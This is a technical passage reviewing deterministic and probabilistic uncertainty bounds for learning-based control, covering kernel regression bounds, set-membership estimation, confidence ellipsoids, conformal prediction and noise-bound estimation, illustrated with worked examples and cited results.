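### From loose formulas to the exact bound

Maddalena, Scharnhorst and Jones (2020), in *Deterministic error bounds for kernel-based learning techniques under bounded noise*, looked for formulas that avoid the optimisation problem. They start from a known result for data without noise. If s is the function of lowest norm that passes through all the data, then

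$$|f(x) - s(x)| \le P(x)\sqrt{\Gamma^2 - \|s\|^2}$$

P(x) depends only on the kernel and on where the measurements are. It is zero at each measured input and larger in the gaps. The square root is the complexity the true function could still have beyond what fitting the data requires. If fitting the data already requires complexity close to Γ, the true function must be close to s.

For noisy data, Maddalena and colleagues add a term for the largest effect the noise could have on s, and another for the difference between s and the smoothed model the engineer would use. The sum is a valid bound and quick to compute, but it is loose because these worst cases may not all occur together for any single function and noise sequence.

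New data can make the bound worse. In a one-dimensional example, increasing the number of measurements from 20 to 100 reduced the average interval widths for two models from 1.20 and 1.35 to about 0.73, but the intervals grew near the ends of the range. The noise term is sensitive to the spacing of the measurements. In a two-dimensional example with 625 measurements, the average error bound was 2.10 when the measurements formed a grid and 3.60 when their positions were random. Adding 44 measurements along the edges reduced the bound for random positions to 2.66. An engineer can keep new data from widening the interval by taking the intersection of the old and new intervals, since the true value lies in both.

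Scharnhorst, Maddalena and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Uncertainty Bounds in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, removed the looseness by solving the worst-case problem itself, which gives the tightest bounds the assumptions allow. This requires solving a new optimisation problem for every input x, and the number of unknowns grows with the data. If a solver works on the maximisation directly and stops early, the value it returns may be too low to be a valid upper bound.

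Lahr, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal kernel regression bounds under energy-bounded noise*, found a much simpler solution for a different noise assumption. They limit the energy of the noise, which is the sum of the squared errors over all measurements, as Bertsekas and Rhodes did in one of their two cases. Call the limit E. The true function and the noise then satisfy two conditions, ‖f‖² ≤ Γ² and Σw² ≤ E. Lahr and colleagues divide the second by a positive number σ² and add it to the first:

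$$\|f\|^2 + \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\sum_k w_k^2 \;\le\; \Gamma^2 + \frac{E}{\sigma^2}$$

Anything that satisfies both conditions also satisfies the combined one, so the worst case under the combined condition is a valid bound whatever the value of σ. It also has an exact formula:

$$f(x) \;\le\; \mu_\sigma(x) + \beta_\sigma\, \mathrm{sd}_\sigma(x), \qquad \beta_\sigma^2 = \Gamma^2 + \frac{E}{\sigma^2} - y^\top (K + \sigma^2 I)^{-1} y$$

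Here y is the list of readings, and K is the table of kernel values between the measured inputs. μ and sd are the mean and standard deviation from Gaussian process regression, a standard method that treats the unknown function as random. This argument treats nothing as random, and σ is a number to adjust separately for each x, not an estimate of the noise level. Lahr and colleagues prove that the lowest value over all σ is exactly the answer to the original worst-case problem. A computer therefore only has to search over σ, and it can stop at any time with a valid bound.

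The energy assumption is weaker than a limit on each error. If 100 errors are each at most 0.1, their total energy is at most 1, but an energy limit of 1 would also allow a single error of 1 with the rest zero. The difference matters most with many measurements. In the earlier case, with x always 1 and noise spread uniformly between −0.5 and 0.5, the feasible set after 99 readings is about 0.02 wide on average under the limit on each error. Under the matching energy limit of 0.25 per reading, it settles at about θ ± 0.41 instead of continuing to shrink, because every new reading also raises the total energy allowed for the noise.

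Lahr and colleagues saw the same effect in simulations with up to 1,000 measurements. Their bounds were much narrower than a standard 99% probabilistic bound when there were few measurements, but stopped improving when there were many, while the probabilistic bound kept shrinking. Lahr and colleagues add that the probabilistic bound's shrinking intervals may be misleading if the noise is biased or correlated.

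Lahr, Scampicchio and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal uncertainty bounds for multivariate kernel regression under bounded noise*, extended the formula to limits on individual errors, limits that depend on direction, and functions with several outputs. The bound is still a Gaussian process mean plus a multiple of its standard deviation, but with one σ for every noise limit. When each error has its own limit, there is one σ per measurement, and a large σ gives that measurement little influence on the bound at x.

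In the two-point example, setting both values of σ to the noise bound, 0.1, gives an interval from 0.68 to 2.03 at x = 0.5. The best values of σ narrow it to the exact interval, 0.76 to 1.88. Lahr and colleagues show that some older formulas amount to fixing σ in advance like this, which is why they are loose.

Because the bound has this familiar form, engineers could use it in existing learning-based controllers built around the mean and standard deviation of a Gaussian process. The controller could also adjust σ while it optimises its plan, since the bound holds for every value it tries.

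### The quadrotor comparison

Lahr and colleagues tested the 2026 bound on a simulated problem inspired by a four-rotor drone. They used it to learn two components of the drone's acceleration as functions of its tilt angle, from 100 or 1,000 measurements disturbed by wind. The wind force could reach 4.0 horizontally and 0.5 vertically, so the noise limit was an ellipse that turned with the drone's tilt.

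Each method's score measures how much wider its bounds were than the exact ones. A score of 0 means the bound is exact, and 1 means it is no better than the bound available without data. The table gives average scores and computing times.

| Method | Noise limit | Score, 100 points | Time, 100 points | Score, 1,000 points | Time, 1,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact convex program | Ellipse | 0.00 | 0.66 s | 0.00 | 302.84 s |
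| Search over σ, 100 steps | Ellipse | 0.00 | 1.46 s | 0.15 | 5.10 s |
| Exact convex program | Uniform | 0.22 | 0.19 s | 0.19 | 34.19 s |
| Scharnhorst and colleagues | Uniform | 0.22 | 0.02 s | 0.19 | 2.68 s |
| Closed formula by Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian | Uniform | 0.70 | 0.01 s | 0.71 | 0.05 s |

The older methods cannot represent an ellipse, so Lahr and colleagues gave them a limit of 4.0 in every direction. This accounts for the whole gap between the bounds of Scharnhorst and colleagues and the exact ones, since the exact program does no better with the same limit. The closed formula from 2025 gives much looser bounds. At its worst, with 100 measurements, it scored 2.09, so ignoring the data would have given a tighter bound.

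Ten times as many measurements made the exact program about 460 times slower, and the five minutes it took is far too long for a drone in flight. The search over σ took about five seconds, but it had not reached the exact answer after its 100 steps. With 1,000 measurements, the search did only slightly better than the method of Scharnhorst and colleagues, 0.15 against 0.19, and took almost twice as long.

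The comparison measures width and speed but doesn't test whether the assumptions would hold for a real drone. Lahr and colleagues drew the true function from the kernel's function space, scaled its norm to equal the assumed limit, and generated wind that was always as strong as the ellipse allowed. In practice, an engineer would have to choose the kernel and estimate the norm limit, and their 2025 paper lists both as open weaknesses.

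The search slowed down at 1,000 measurements because more than 95% of the best values of σ were infinite, so those noise limits had no effect on the bound. This suggests that an engineer can reduce computation by discarding most of the data before computing the bound. The guarantee still holds because leaving out a measurement can only enlarge the feasible set. Lahr and colleagues note that the usual probabilistic bounds do not allow this.

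## The probabilistic view: sets that hold with a stated probability

An engineer seldom knows the largest error that could occur, only the largest observed so far, and some common noise models have no maximum. *On Uniform Error Bounds for Kernel Regression under Non-Gaussian Noise* (Teutsch, Molodchyk and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of normal distributions for thermal noise in resistors and hyperbolic distributions for errors in wind-power forecasts. Any hard bound on such noise is a guess, so researchers who take the probabilistic view would rather accept a small, stated chance of error.

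Engineers can test the stated probability, usually in simulation because the parameters of a real machine are never observed directly. If a method claims 95% coverage, an engineer can simulate 1,000 data sets from a known system and count how often the uncertainty set misses the true parameters. About 50 misses would fit the claim, and 80 would refute it. Data can also refute a noise bound, but can never confirm one. Very small failure rates are harder to check, since ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence takes about 300,000 trials without a failure.

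In *Non-asymptotic Bounds of Learning-based Linear MPC With Input Constraints*, Lei, Siriya and colleagues (2026) present a predictive controller that learns a model without starting from a known, bounded set of possible parameters. Most controllers of this kind start from such a set, which Lei and colleagues consider restrictive in practice. Their controller also allows noise of any size. It always respects the limits on its inputs, but it has no hard limits on the state, and its stability guarantee holds only with high probability.

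### Confidence ellipsoids from least squares

The textbook confidence region around a least-squares estimate is an ellipsoid. *Time-Uniform Self-Normalized Concentration for Vector-Valued Processes* (2023) points out that this region is no longer valid if the inputs are not fixed in advance or the noise is not independent and identically distributed. In a control loop, the inputs are never fixed in advance. If a gust pushes a drone, for example, the controller's next input depends on where the drone ended up.

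Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári (2011), in *Online Least Squares Estimation with Self-Normalized Processes*, solved this problem for sub-Gaussian noise. They assume that each error η, given everything that happened before it, satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{\lambda \eta} \mid \text{past}\big] \le e^{\lambda^2 R^2/2} \quad \text{for every } \lambda$$

For normal noise with mean zero, R is the standard deviation. Noise with mean zero that never exceeds e in magnitude also satisfies the condition, with R = e. The condition requires the expected error to be zero at every step, whatever has happened so far.

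The proof resembles an argument about gambling. Imagine a gambler who starts with 1 unit of money and bets on the sign of each coming error. Under the sub-Gaussian condition, the bets in the proof have no expected gain, so the chance that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues average this wealth over bets of many sizes. For the straight line y = θx + noise, the average is

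$$M_t = \sqrt{\frac{v}{v+V_t}}\; \exp\!\left(\frac{S_t^2}{2R^2 (v+V_t)}\right), \qquad V_t = \sum_{k=1}^t x_k^2, \quad S_t = \sum_{k=1}^t x_k \eta_k$$

where v is any positive number chosen in advance. The least-squares estimate is wrong by exactly S_t/V_t, so a large error makes M_t large. With probability at least 1 − δ, M_t never exceeds 1/δ, and rearranging this gives

$$|\hat\theta_t - \theta| \;\le\; \frac{R}{V_t}\sqrt{2(v+V_t)\,\log\!\left(\frac{1}{\delta}\sqrt{\frac{v+V_t}{v}}\right)} \quad \text{for every } t$$

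With several unknowns, the interval becomes an ellipsoid that is narrow in directions where the inputs have varied a lot. *Residual Bootstrap Exploration for Stochastic Linear Bandit* (2022) gives a common version:

$$(\theta-\hat\theta_t)^\top V_t\, (\theta-\hat\theta_t) \le \beta_t^2, \qquad \beta_t = R\sqrt{d \log\frac{1+tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,C$$

Here d is the number of unknowns, L is an upper bound on the size of the inputs, and C is an upper bound on the size of θ. The matrix V_t is the sum of zzᵀ over the inputs z, plus λ times the identity matrix. Adding λ keeps the estimate stable when there are few data but shrinks it towards zero, and the last term accounts for this shrinkage.

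Researchers are still refining these sets. *Gray-Box Optimization using Optimism in the Face of Uncertainty* (2026) uses a bound by Simpson and colleagues that improves on the older results. *Vector-valued self-normalized concentration inequalities beyond sub-Gaussianity* (2025) extends the approach to other kinds of noise.

### One step, a thousand decisions and all time

A guarantee that holds for every t at once is much stronger than one that holds at each t separately. Suppose an engineer recomputes an ordinary 95% interval after each measurement. Each interval has a 5% chance of missing θ, but the chance that at least one of them misses is about 37% over the first 100 measurements and 53% over the first 1,000, and it approaches 100% as the measurements continue.

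A set that is valid for all time has at most a 5% chance of ever missing the true value. One way to build it is to divide the 5% among the steps, giving step t a share proportional to 1/t². The gambling argument covers all steps at once and gives narrower intervals than this division does. The table shows the half-widths for x = 1, v = 1 and normal noise with a standard deviation of 0.25.

| Measurements | Valid at this step only | Valid for all time, gambling argument | Valid for all time, divided 5% |
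|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.082 | 0.117 |
| 10,000 | 0.0049 | 0.0097 | 0.0157 |

A controller needs the all-time version if it updates its model as it runs and must never act on a set that excludes the truth. If the engineer builds one set from a fixed amount of data and never updates it, the version in the first column is enough.

The same issue arises when a guarantee applies to each decision separately. A 99% guarantee per decision allows an expected ten failures in 1,000 decisions. If the failures are independent, the chance of having none is about 1 in 23,000. If all the decisions instead rely on a single set that has a 99% chance of being valid, there is a 99% chance of no failures and a 1% chance of many. The per-decision figure is 99% in both cases, so an engineer cannot tell from it which risk the system carries.

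An engineer who doesn't know how failures are related can guarantee a 99% chance of no failures over 1,000 decisions by requiring 99.999% for each decision. With normal noise, this increases the half-width only from 2.58 to 4.42 standard deviations. But the calculation assumes that the normal distribution is accurate for errors that occur once in 100,000 measurements, and most engineers have little data on errors that rare.

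### Set-membership estimation for noise of unlimited size

Brändle and colleagues keep the logic of set-membership estimation but replace the limit on each error with a limit on the errors' average size. They study systems of the form x_{t+1} = θz_t + w_t, where z_t can be any known function of the state and input. The noise must be independent and identically distributed, with mean zero, sub-Gaussian tails and a known covariance matrix. The engineer first rescales the data so that this matrix becomes the identity.

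The next step is to place all N errors side by side in a matrix W. No single error has a limit, but the sample covariance, WWᵀ/N, is very likely to be close to the true one. A standard result on random matrices implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\frac{1}{N} W W^\top \preceq \left(1+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt N}\right)^{2} I, \qquad \kappa = c_1\sqrt{n_x} + \sqrt{\frac{1}{c_2}\log\frac{2}{\delta}}$$

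For normal noise, c₁ = 1 and c₂ = 1/2. Brändle and colleagues note that researchers often do not work out tight constants for other distributions, although an engineer who can sample the noise could estimate them.

The true errors equal X − θZ, where X holds the observed next states and Z the corresponding values of z. The engineer therefore keeps every θ for which X − θZ passes the same test:

$$\Theta_N = \left\{\theta : \frac{1}{N}(X-\theta Z)(X-\theta Z)^\top \preceq \left(1+\frac{\kappa}{\sqrt N}\right)^{2} I \right\}$$

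The true θ meets the condition whenever the noise does, so the set contains the true θ with probability at least 1 − δ. The set is centred on the least-squares estimate, and existing methods for designing robust controllers can use it directly in this form.

A simple example shows how fast the set shrinks. It has one unknown, x always equal to 1, and normal noise with a standard deviation of 1. For any candidate θ, the average squared error is that of the least-squares fit, which is close to 1, plus the squared distance between θ and the least-squares estimate. With δ = 0.05, κ is about 3.72, and the half-widths are:

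| Measurements | Allowed average squared error | Half-width of the set | Half-width of a 95% least-squares interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.88 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 1.076 | 0.28 | 0.020 |
| 1,000,000 | 1.0074 | 0.086 | 0.0020 |

The squared half-width is the gap between the allowed and actual averages. That gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so the half-width shrinks only as N^(−1/4), compared with 1/√N for least squares and 1/N for the feasible set under a tight noise bound. The energy-bounded set in the earlier kernel example stopped shrinking because its limit stayed at three times the true average, which kept the gap from closing.

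Brändle and colleagues prove this rate assuming persistent excitation and the usual convergence of least squares. In a simulation with three unknown parameters and a sine term, the volume of the set fell about a thousandfold as N rose from 1,000 to 10 million. This drop matches a rate of N^(−1/4) in each of the three directions, which suggests that the slow rate is not an artefact of the proof.

The method converges more slowly, but it works for nonlinear systems and can reveal a wrong noise assumption. If the true variance is larger than the engineer assumed, the set eventually becomes empty. In the one-parameter example, this would typically take about 1,400 measurements if the true standard deviation were 1.1. If the variance is smaller than assumed, the set may never shrink to a point.

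Brändle and colleagues tested this on a simulated oscillator with two states. They assumed the noise had a standard deviation of 1, then ran 100 simulations at that level and another 100 at 1.1. They designed a controller from each uncertainty set. When the assumption was correct, their controller approached the best possible one, but more slowly than a controller based on a least-squares ellipsoid. A third controller, from an older set-membership method, never converged to the best one.

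When the true value was 1.1, their set became empty, which revealed the mistake. The other two methods kept producing controllers without warning, and the least-squares ellipsoid contained the true system 93% of the time instead of the stated 95%. A drop was expected, but if the 93% comes from the 100 runs, chance alone could explain it.

### Kernel bounds that let errors cancel

Teutsch and colleagues apply the probabilistic view to functions with no known formula. Like the worst-case kernel bounds, theirs require the engineer to know the kernel and a limit Γ on the function's norm. The difference is in the treatment of noise. A kernel estimate at x is a weighted sum of the readings, with weights h_i(x), so the noise shifts it by Σ h_i(x)w_i. Their bound is

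$$|f(x)-\mu(x)| \;\le\; \Gamma\,\tilde\sigma(x) \;+\; \Big|\sum_i h_i(x)\, w_i\Big|$$

The first term is large where there are few nearby measurements and would remain even without noise.

Suppose an estimate is a weighted sum of 100 readings, each with a weight of 0.01 and an error of at most 0.1 in either direction. If every error is at its limit in the same direction, the estimate shifts by 0.1. If the errors are independent and average zero, they mostly cancel, and the shift exceeds 0.039 with probability at most 0.001. With 10,000 equally weighted readings, the worst case is still 0.1, but the probabilistic limit falls to 0.0039. Teutsch and colleagues call deterministic bounds overly conservative for similar reasons. An exact worst-case set computed from the data can be much narrower than 0.1, but only if the errors often come close to their limits.

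This calculation applies to one x, chosen in advance. A controller searches over many inputs and may choose one where the bound fails, so it needs a bound that holds at every x simultaneously. Teutsch and colleagues cover the range of inputs with a grid, divide the allowed failure probability among the grid points and over time, and add a margin for the gaps between the points.

Extending the bound from one point to the whole grid widens it more when the engineer knows less about the noise. With sub-Gaussian noise, the multiplier for a failure probability of 0.001 rises from 3.9 at one point to 5.4 over 1,000 points. If the engineer knows only the variance, it rises from 32 to 1,000. Sub-exponential noise falls between these cases. Its tails are heavier than those of sub-Gaussian noise, but it still rarely takes very large values.

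The bounds were tested on a safe-control problem from Lahr and colleagues' 2025 paper, which has one state, one input and partly unknown dynamics. At each of 1,000 test states between −2 and 2, the controller must find an input that keeps the next state above a limit for every function within the bound. The success rate is the share of states where such an input exists, so it measures how cautious a bound is, not how often the system breaks the limit.

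With sub-Gaussian noise, the new bound had the highest success rate when there was a lot of data, but an older bound was up to 1.1 percentage points better when there was little. The success rates differed much more with chi-squared noise, which is sub-exponential. The bound designed for sub-exponential noise reached a success rate of 71.6% after 1,000 measurements. The success rate of another bound, which replaces extreme readings with zero, fell to 0% after 50 measurements, and two others, including the variance-only bound, never succeeded. An engineer who doesn't know the type of noise may therefore get a valid bound with which the controller can't certify anything.

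### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction does not require a known noise bound or an assumed type of noise distribution. An engineer takes any trained model, collects new cases not used in training, and records the size of the model's error on each.

Suppose there are 99 calibration errors and the engineer accepts a 10% failure rate. The next case will bring a hundredth error. If nothing distinguishes it from the others in advance, it is equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. The half-width of the interval is therefore the 90th smallest calibration error. If that error is 0.4 and the model predicts 2.3, the interval runs from 1.9 to 2.7. In general, with M errors and a failure rate α, the half-width is the error with rank

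$$k = \lceil (M+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

The brackets mean rounding up. When k is larger than M, there are too few calibration errors and the interval has to be infinite. A finite interval with a 1% failure rate needs at least 99 calibration errors, and one with a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 needs at least 99,999.

The argument depends on exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and test cases would not change their joint probability. Cases drawn independently from the same source are exchangeable. Exchangeability can fail if conditions change after calibration.

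Coverage also holds only on average over cases. Suppose a drone flies in calm air 90% of the time and in gusts 10% of the time. An interval that always covers the truth in calm air but never in gusts, when the pilot most needs it, still has 90% coverage. Coverage varies with the calibration sample too. With 99 calibration errors from a continuous distribution, the interval's long-run coverage averages 90%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points.

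Conformal intervals also cover a different quantity from the feasible set. In this example, the interval covers the next reading, including its noise, but does not bound the true system's parameters. To design a controller, an engineer still has to relate the prediction error to the controller's behavior.

*Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability* (Jahanshahi and Chen, 2026) makes this connection for a safety filter, a program that changes a controller's input only when needed to avoid danger. The paper's simulated vehicle moves in a plane among circular obstacles. It measures its position with noise and estimates its velocity, so its estimated state is always slightly wrong.

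Consecutive errors in a run are related, so individual time steps are not exchangeable. Jahanshahi and Chen therefore treat each run as one case and record only its largest estimation error. With 500 calibration runs and an allowed failure rate of 5%, the rule selects the 476th smallest of these errors, 0.0742. They add an allowance for error growth between measurements, enlarge the obstacles accordingly, and compute which inputs keep the estimated state safe. The true state then avoids the obstacles throughout a five-second run with probability at least 95%.

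They report that safety in the simulations exceeded 95%, and attribute this to other cautious parts of the design, including hard limits of 0.1 on the disturbances and measurement errors. The method therefore still needs a noise bound. Calibration also requires the true state, which may be available in a laboratory but not in use. Because the filter affects which states the vehicle visits, the engineer may have to repeat the calibration with the new filter until the error limit stops changing.

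In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) instead recalibrate their filter during a run, making it more cautious after a miss and less cautious after a success. With a target miss rate of 10%, a starting rate of 10% and an adjustment rate of 0.05, the share of misses over 1,000 steps must be within 1.9 percentage points of the target. They describe this as a soft guarantee. It limits how often the filter misjudges a learned safety score, but the misses could all occur close together, and the score itself may be wrong.

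### The worst-case reply

Supporters of the worst-case view answer that probabilistic methods replace an assumption about the size of errors with one about their pattern. Least squares works by averaging, and *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* (2026) points out that it fails against adversarial attacks because biased disturbances do not average to zero.

The steady wind in the earlier example made the least-squares interval exclude the true θ, while the feasible set still contained it but stopped shrinking. Brändle and colleagues acknowledge that their set can't be guaranteed to converge against an adversary either. If the true slope is 1.2 and the adversary adds 0.1x to every reading, the data are the same as those from a line with slope 1.3.

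Some estimators can tolerate a limited form of attack. *System Identification under Noise and Attack Regimes* proposes a median-based estimator to find and remove attacked readings, followed by least squares on the rest. The method relies on the attacks having a median of zero, so an opponent who pushes the readings the same way at every step would defeat it.

Correlation without bias is easier to handle. *Linear Bandits with Non-i.i.d. Noise* (2025) constructs ellipsoids that remain valid for all time when errors depend on earlier ones, and Teutsch and colleagues allow any correlation as long as the engineer has an upper limit on it. Strong correlation can widen the probabilistic limit considerably. In the example with 100 equal weights, perfectly correlated errors would not cancel, and the probabilistic limit would be ten times as wide, or 0.39, which is worse than the worst-case limit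 of 0.1 that holds for any correlation.

Conformal prediction can tolerate a constant bias, such as a steady wind, because the bias also enlarges the errors measured during calibration. It does not protect against an opponent who starts disturbing the system only after calibration.

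## Is the noise bounded, and is the bound known?

The feasible set contains the true model as long as every error stays within the noise bound, even if the errors are biased, correlated or chosen by an adversary. A single larger error can rule out the true model, and later data cannot bring it back because the feasible set can only shrink.

If the noise has no maximum, errors beyond the bound will occur sooner or later. For example, if the errors follow a normal distribution and the engineer sets the bound at four standard deviations, about one error in 16,000 will exceed it, and 10,000 measurements have a 47% chance of including at least one such error. The probabilistic sets for unbounded noise avoid this problem, but the worst-case view applies only if the noise has a real limit and the engineer knows a number at least that large.

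Much recent work takes the noise bound as given. *Control-Oriented System Identification* (2025), a survey, describes methods that assume a known bound on the disturbance. In *Robust Adaptive Time-Varying Control Barrier Function with Application to Robotic Surface Treatment* (2025), the engineer must choose a bound that covers every disturbance in the data.

### Bounds that are too small or too large

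The three measurements from the first worked example were (1, 2.3), (2, 3.8) and (−1, −1.6). If the true θ is 2, the errors were 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 in size, so any assumed bound of at least 0.4 is correct for these data.

| Assumed bound | Feasible set after two measurements | Feasible set after three | Is θ = 2 in the final set? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 2.02 to 2.04 | empty | no |
| 0.38 | 1.92 to 2.09 | 1.92 to 1.98 | no |
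| 0.5 | 1.8 to 2.15 | 1.8 to 2.1 | yes |
| 1.0 | 1.4 to 2.4 | 1.4 to 2.4 | yes |

With a bound of 0.28, two measurements give the narrowest set in the table. That set is wrong, but the engineer can detect the mistake from the third measurement. With a bound of 0.38, the engineer gets no warning even after all three measurements, and anyone judging the bounds by the width of the set would choose 0.38.

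More data may expose the mistake, but often late. Suppose x is always 1, the noise is uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and the engineer assumes a bound of 0.45. One error in ten exceeds that bound in magnitude, so the set excludes θ after ten readings on average. The set becomes empty only when the gap between the largest and smallest noise values exceeds 0.9, which takes 20 readings on average. For about half of that time, the engineer is using a set that excludes θ. A smaller mistake takes longer to show. With an assumed bound of 0.495, the set excludes θ after 100 readings on average and becomes empty after 200.

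An engineer may never detect a constant bias from the readings. If a sensor always reads 0.6 too high and the engineer assumes a bound of 0.5, the feasible set runs from θ + 0.1 to θ + 1.1, which excludes the true value θ. Every reading gives the same interval, so the set never becomes empty.

An overstated bound, as the earlier case of 0.6 instead of 0.5 showed, stops the feasible set from shrinking to a point. If x is always 1, the noise never exceeds W, and the engineer assumes a larger bound, W′, then

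$$\text{width} = 2W' - \big(\max_t w_t - \min_t w_t\big) \;\ge\; 2(W' - W)$$

The gap between the largest and smallest noise values never exceeds 2W, however many readings are taken. If the true bound W is 0.5 and the assumed bound W′ is 0.55, the width of the feasible set stays above 0.1. With uniform noise, the 95% least-squares interval becomes narrower than the feasible set after about 85 readings. A 10% safety margin is therefore enough to remove the feasible set's long-run advantage over least squares.

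The excess matters less when inputs are larger, since at a constant x the minimum width is 2(W′ − W)/|x|. Similarly, in the corresponding theorem by Li and colleagues, the remaining uncertainty is smaller when the data vary more, and it grows with the square root of the number of states. Shakouri and colleagues show that even without noise, the radius of the feasible set is at least the assumed bound divided by a number that depends on the data.

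For a safety guarantee, it is still better to overstate the bound than to understate it. Overstating it may leave the controller with no input that is safe for every model in the set, but the engineer will notice that.

### What the data can refute

An empty feasible set proves that at least one assumption is wrong, but a non-empty set shows only that the assumptions fit the data so far. Milanese and Novara call such assumptions provisionally "validated", citing the philosopher Karl Popper.

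Their test covers the noise bound, e, and the Lipschitz constant, g, together. At each measured input, the upper bound from all the data must not fall below that measurement's own floor:

$$\min_k \big(y_k + e + g|x_t - x_k|\big) \;\ge\; y_t - e \quad \text{for every } t$$

This condition is necessary for any function to fit the assumptions. If the inequality is strict for every measurement, it is also sufficient, so the test is inconclusive only in the borderline case. We can rewrite it as a check on every pair of measurements:

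$$|y_i - y_j| \;\le\; 2e + g|x_i - x_j|$$

Two readings can differ because both contain noise or because the function changes between them. If they differ by more than these two causes together allow, either the noise bound e or the Lipschitz constant g is too small. In the earlier two-point example, raising e from 0.1 to 0.2 lowered the smallest admissible g from 0.2 to zero. This check can therefore miss a g that is far too small when e is larger than it needs to be.

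According to *Data-driven system analysis of nonlinear systems using polynomial approximation* (2021), a polynomial may explain all the data because the true function is a polynomial, because the data are too sparse, or because the noise bound hides the difference between the polynomial and the true function.

In *Certifying Plans under Model Mismatch*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the Lipschitz constant is wrong. Their program, ForeReach, checks a fixed sequence of control inputs before a robot carries it out. The engineer supplies a simulator, a few measured transitions of the real system, a bound on the measurement error, and the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the simulator's error can change between situations. ForeReach applies the pairwise test, then computes a tube of possible states and certifies the sequence if the tube avoids every obstacle.

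In one experiment, the simulator's error changed 31.7 times as fast as the supplied limit allowed, but the data still passed the pairwise test. Without measurement noise, the certificate was false because the tube was too narrow to contain the real trajectory, which hit the obstacle. With noise, the data passed again, but the noise widened the tube so much that ForeReach did not certify the plan. The pairwise test detected the wrong limit only after Huang and colleagues halved it, and then in only 9 of 140 conditions.

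More data would not make this test a proof, because a narrow spike could still lie between measurements. Huang and colleagues therefore require the limit to come from outside the data, for example from known equations with parameters in known ranges. They use slopes between measured points only to propose candidate limits, which the test may reject.

Milanese and Novara used the data to choose g. They fitted a neural network to the water-heater readings, found that its steepest slope was 2.5, and set g to 2.7. This is a reasonable estimate if the network is a good fit, but a smooth network can miss a steep part of the true function.

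### Learning the bound from data

An engineer who does not know the noise bound can ask for the smallest one that the data allow. Li and colleagues compute it by finding, for each candidate θ, the largest error that θ would imply, and then choosing the candidate for which this is smallest:

$$\bar{w}_T = \min_\theta \max_t |y_t - \theta x_t|$$

In the three-point example, the best candidate is 1.95, which implies errors of 0.35, 0.1 and 0.35. The learned bound is therefore 0.35, although one error was really 0.4. The learned bound cannot exceed the true one, because the true θ is among the candidates and all its errors are within the true bound. If the engineer used 0.35 as the noise bound, the feasible set would contain only 1.95 and exclude the true θ.

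Li and colleagues prove that the learned bound approaches the true one as data accumulate. The learned bound falls short because of the remaining uncertainty about θ and the gap between the true limit and the largest error so far. Both shrink in proportion to 1/T for noise such as uniform or truncated normal. Their method, UCB-SME (UCB stands for "upper confidence bound"), adds a margin to the learned bound that is large enough to cover this shortfall with high probability.

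The resulting set shrinks at the same 1/T rate as with a known bound, but the guarantee on its size is worse by a factor of the square root of the number of states (2 for a system with four states). The set is also now valid only with a stated probability. The margin depends on how often the noise comes close to its limits and how strongly the data vary, and an engineer who doesn't know the noise bound may not know these either.

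A learned bound can be far too small if the engineer assumes the wrong noise distribution. Suppose x is always 1, and the engineer has 99 readings and believes the noise is uniform. The learned bound is half the gap between the largest and smallest readings. If the noise is uniform, increasing this bound by about 5% gives it a 95% chance of covering the true limit. But if the noise is normal with a standard deviation of 0.1, cut off at ±0.5, the learned bound will be about 0.25, and a 5% increase leaves it at about half the true limit. The resulting set then contains θ only about a third of the time.

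In the Boeing simulations, the sets from UCB-SME were smaller than the 90% least-squares regions and shrank faster. The learned bound approached the true bound from below, and the version with the margin approached it from above. Computing UCB-SME efficiently is still an open problem.

*Set Membership identification of linear systems with guaranteed simulation accuracy* (Lauricella and Fagiano, 2020) estimates the noise bound for a stable linear system whose output is measured with noise. A model predicts the next output from earlier readings, which are noisy too, so the gap between a prediction and the next reading can exceed the noise bound. Suppose each output is half the previous one plus a known input, and each reading can be off by up to 0.1. A one-step prediction can differ from the next reading by 0.15, because half the error in the earlier reading adds to the error in the new one.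 A ten-step prediction can differ from the corresponding reading by only slightly more than 0.1, because the earlier error has halved ten times.

Lauricella and Fagiano use this fading in their procedure:

1. They start with an assumed noise bound close to zero.
2. For predictions further and further ahead, they compute the smallest additional error needed to explain the data, until it levels off.
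3. They add this final value to the assumed bound.
4. They check that the additional error now falls to zero for long predictions.

The theorem shows that some finite amount of data is enough to bring the estimate as close as we like to the true bound, but it doesn't give the amount. The data must eventually cover all the relevant combinations of inputs, outputs and noise, including noise near its limits. The system must also be stable, and the model must have at least as many past terms as the real system.

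Because finite data give underestimates, Lauricella and Fagiano multiply the estimated prediction error by a safety factor greater than 1. For functions without a known formula, *Nonlinear system identification in Sobolev spaces* (2019) similarly multiplies the smallest noise bound that the data allow by a factor slightly above 1. In the three-point example, a factor of 1.1 would raise the bound from 0.35 to 0.385, which still excludes the true θ. Including it would require a factor of at least 1.14, which the engineer could not work out from the measurements.

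Lauricella and Fagiano write that nobody will ever know in practice whether a safety factor is too large. They are too optimistic in saying that an empty feasible set makes it easy to see when one is too small, because a factor can be too small without making the set empty. The factor of 1.1 produces the set from 1.915 to 1.985, which is wrong but not empty. Repeating the check on new data, as they recommend, would catch some of these cases.

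New data can also support a weaker guarantee. The 2021 polynomial work searches for a bound on the function's higher derivatives. It accepts a value only if the feasible set is non-empty and the estimated risk that a new sample falls outside the predicted range, plus a margin for chance, is below a limit. For example, if 299 independent new samples all fell inside the range, an engineer could be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%. The guarantee covers only samples gathered in the same way as the test data and, like conformal prediction, does not certify that the range holds everywhere.

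### Allowing for outliers

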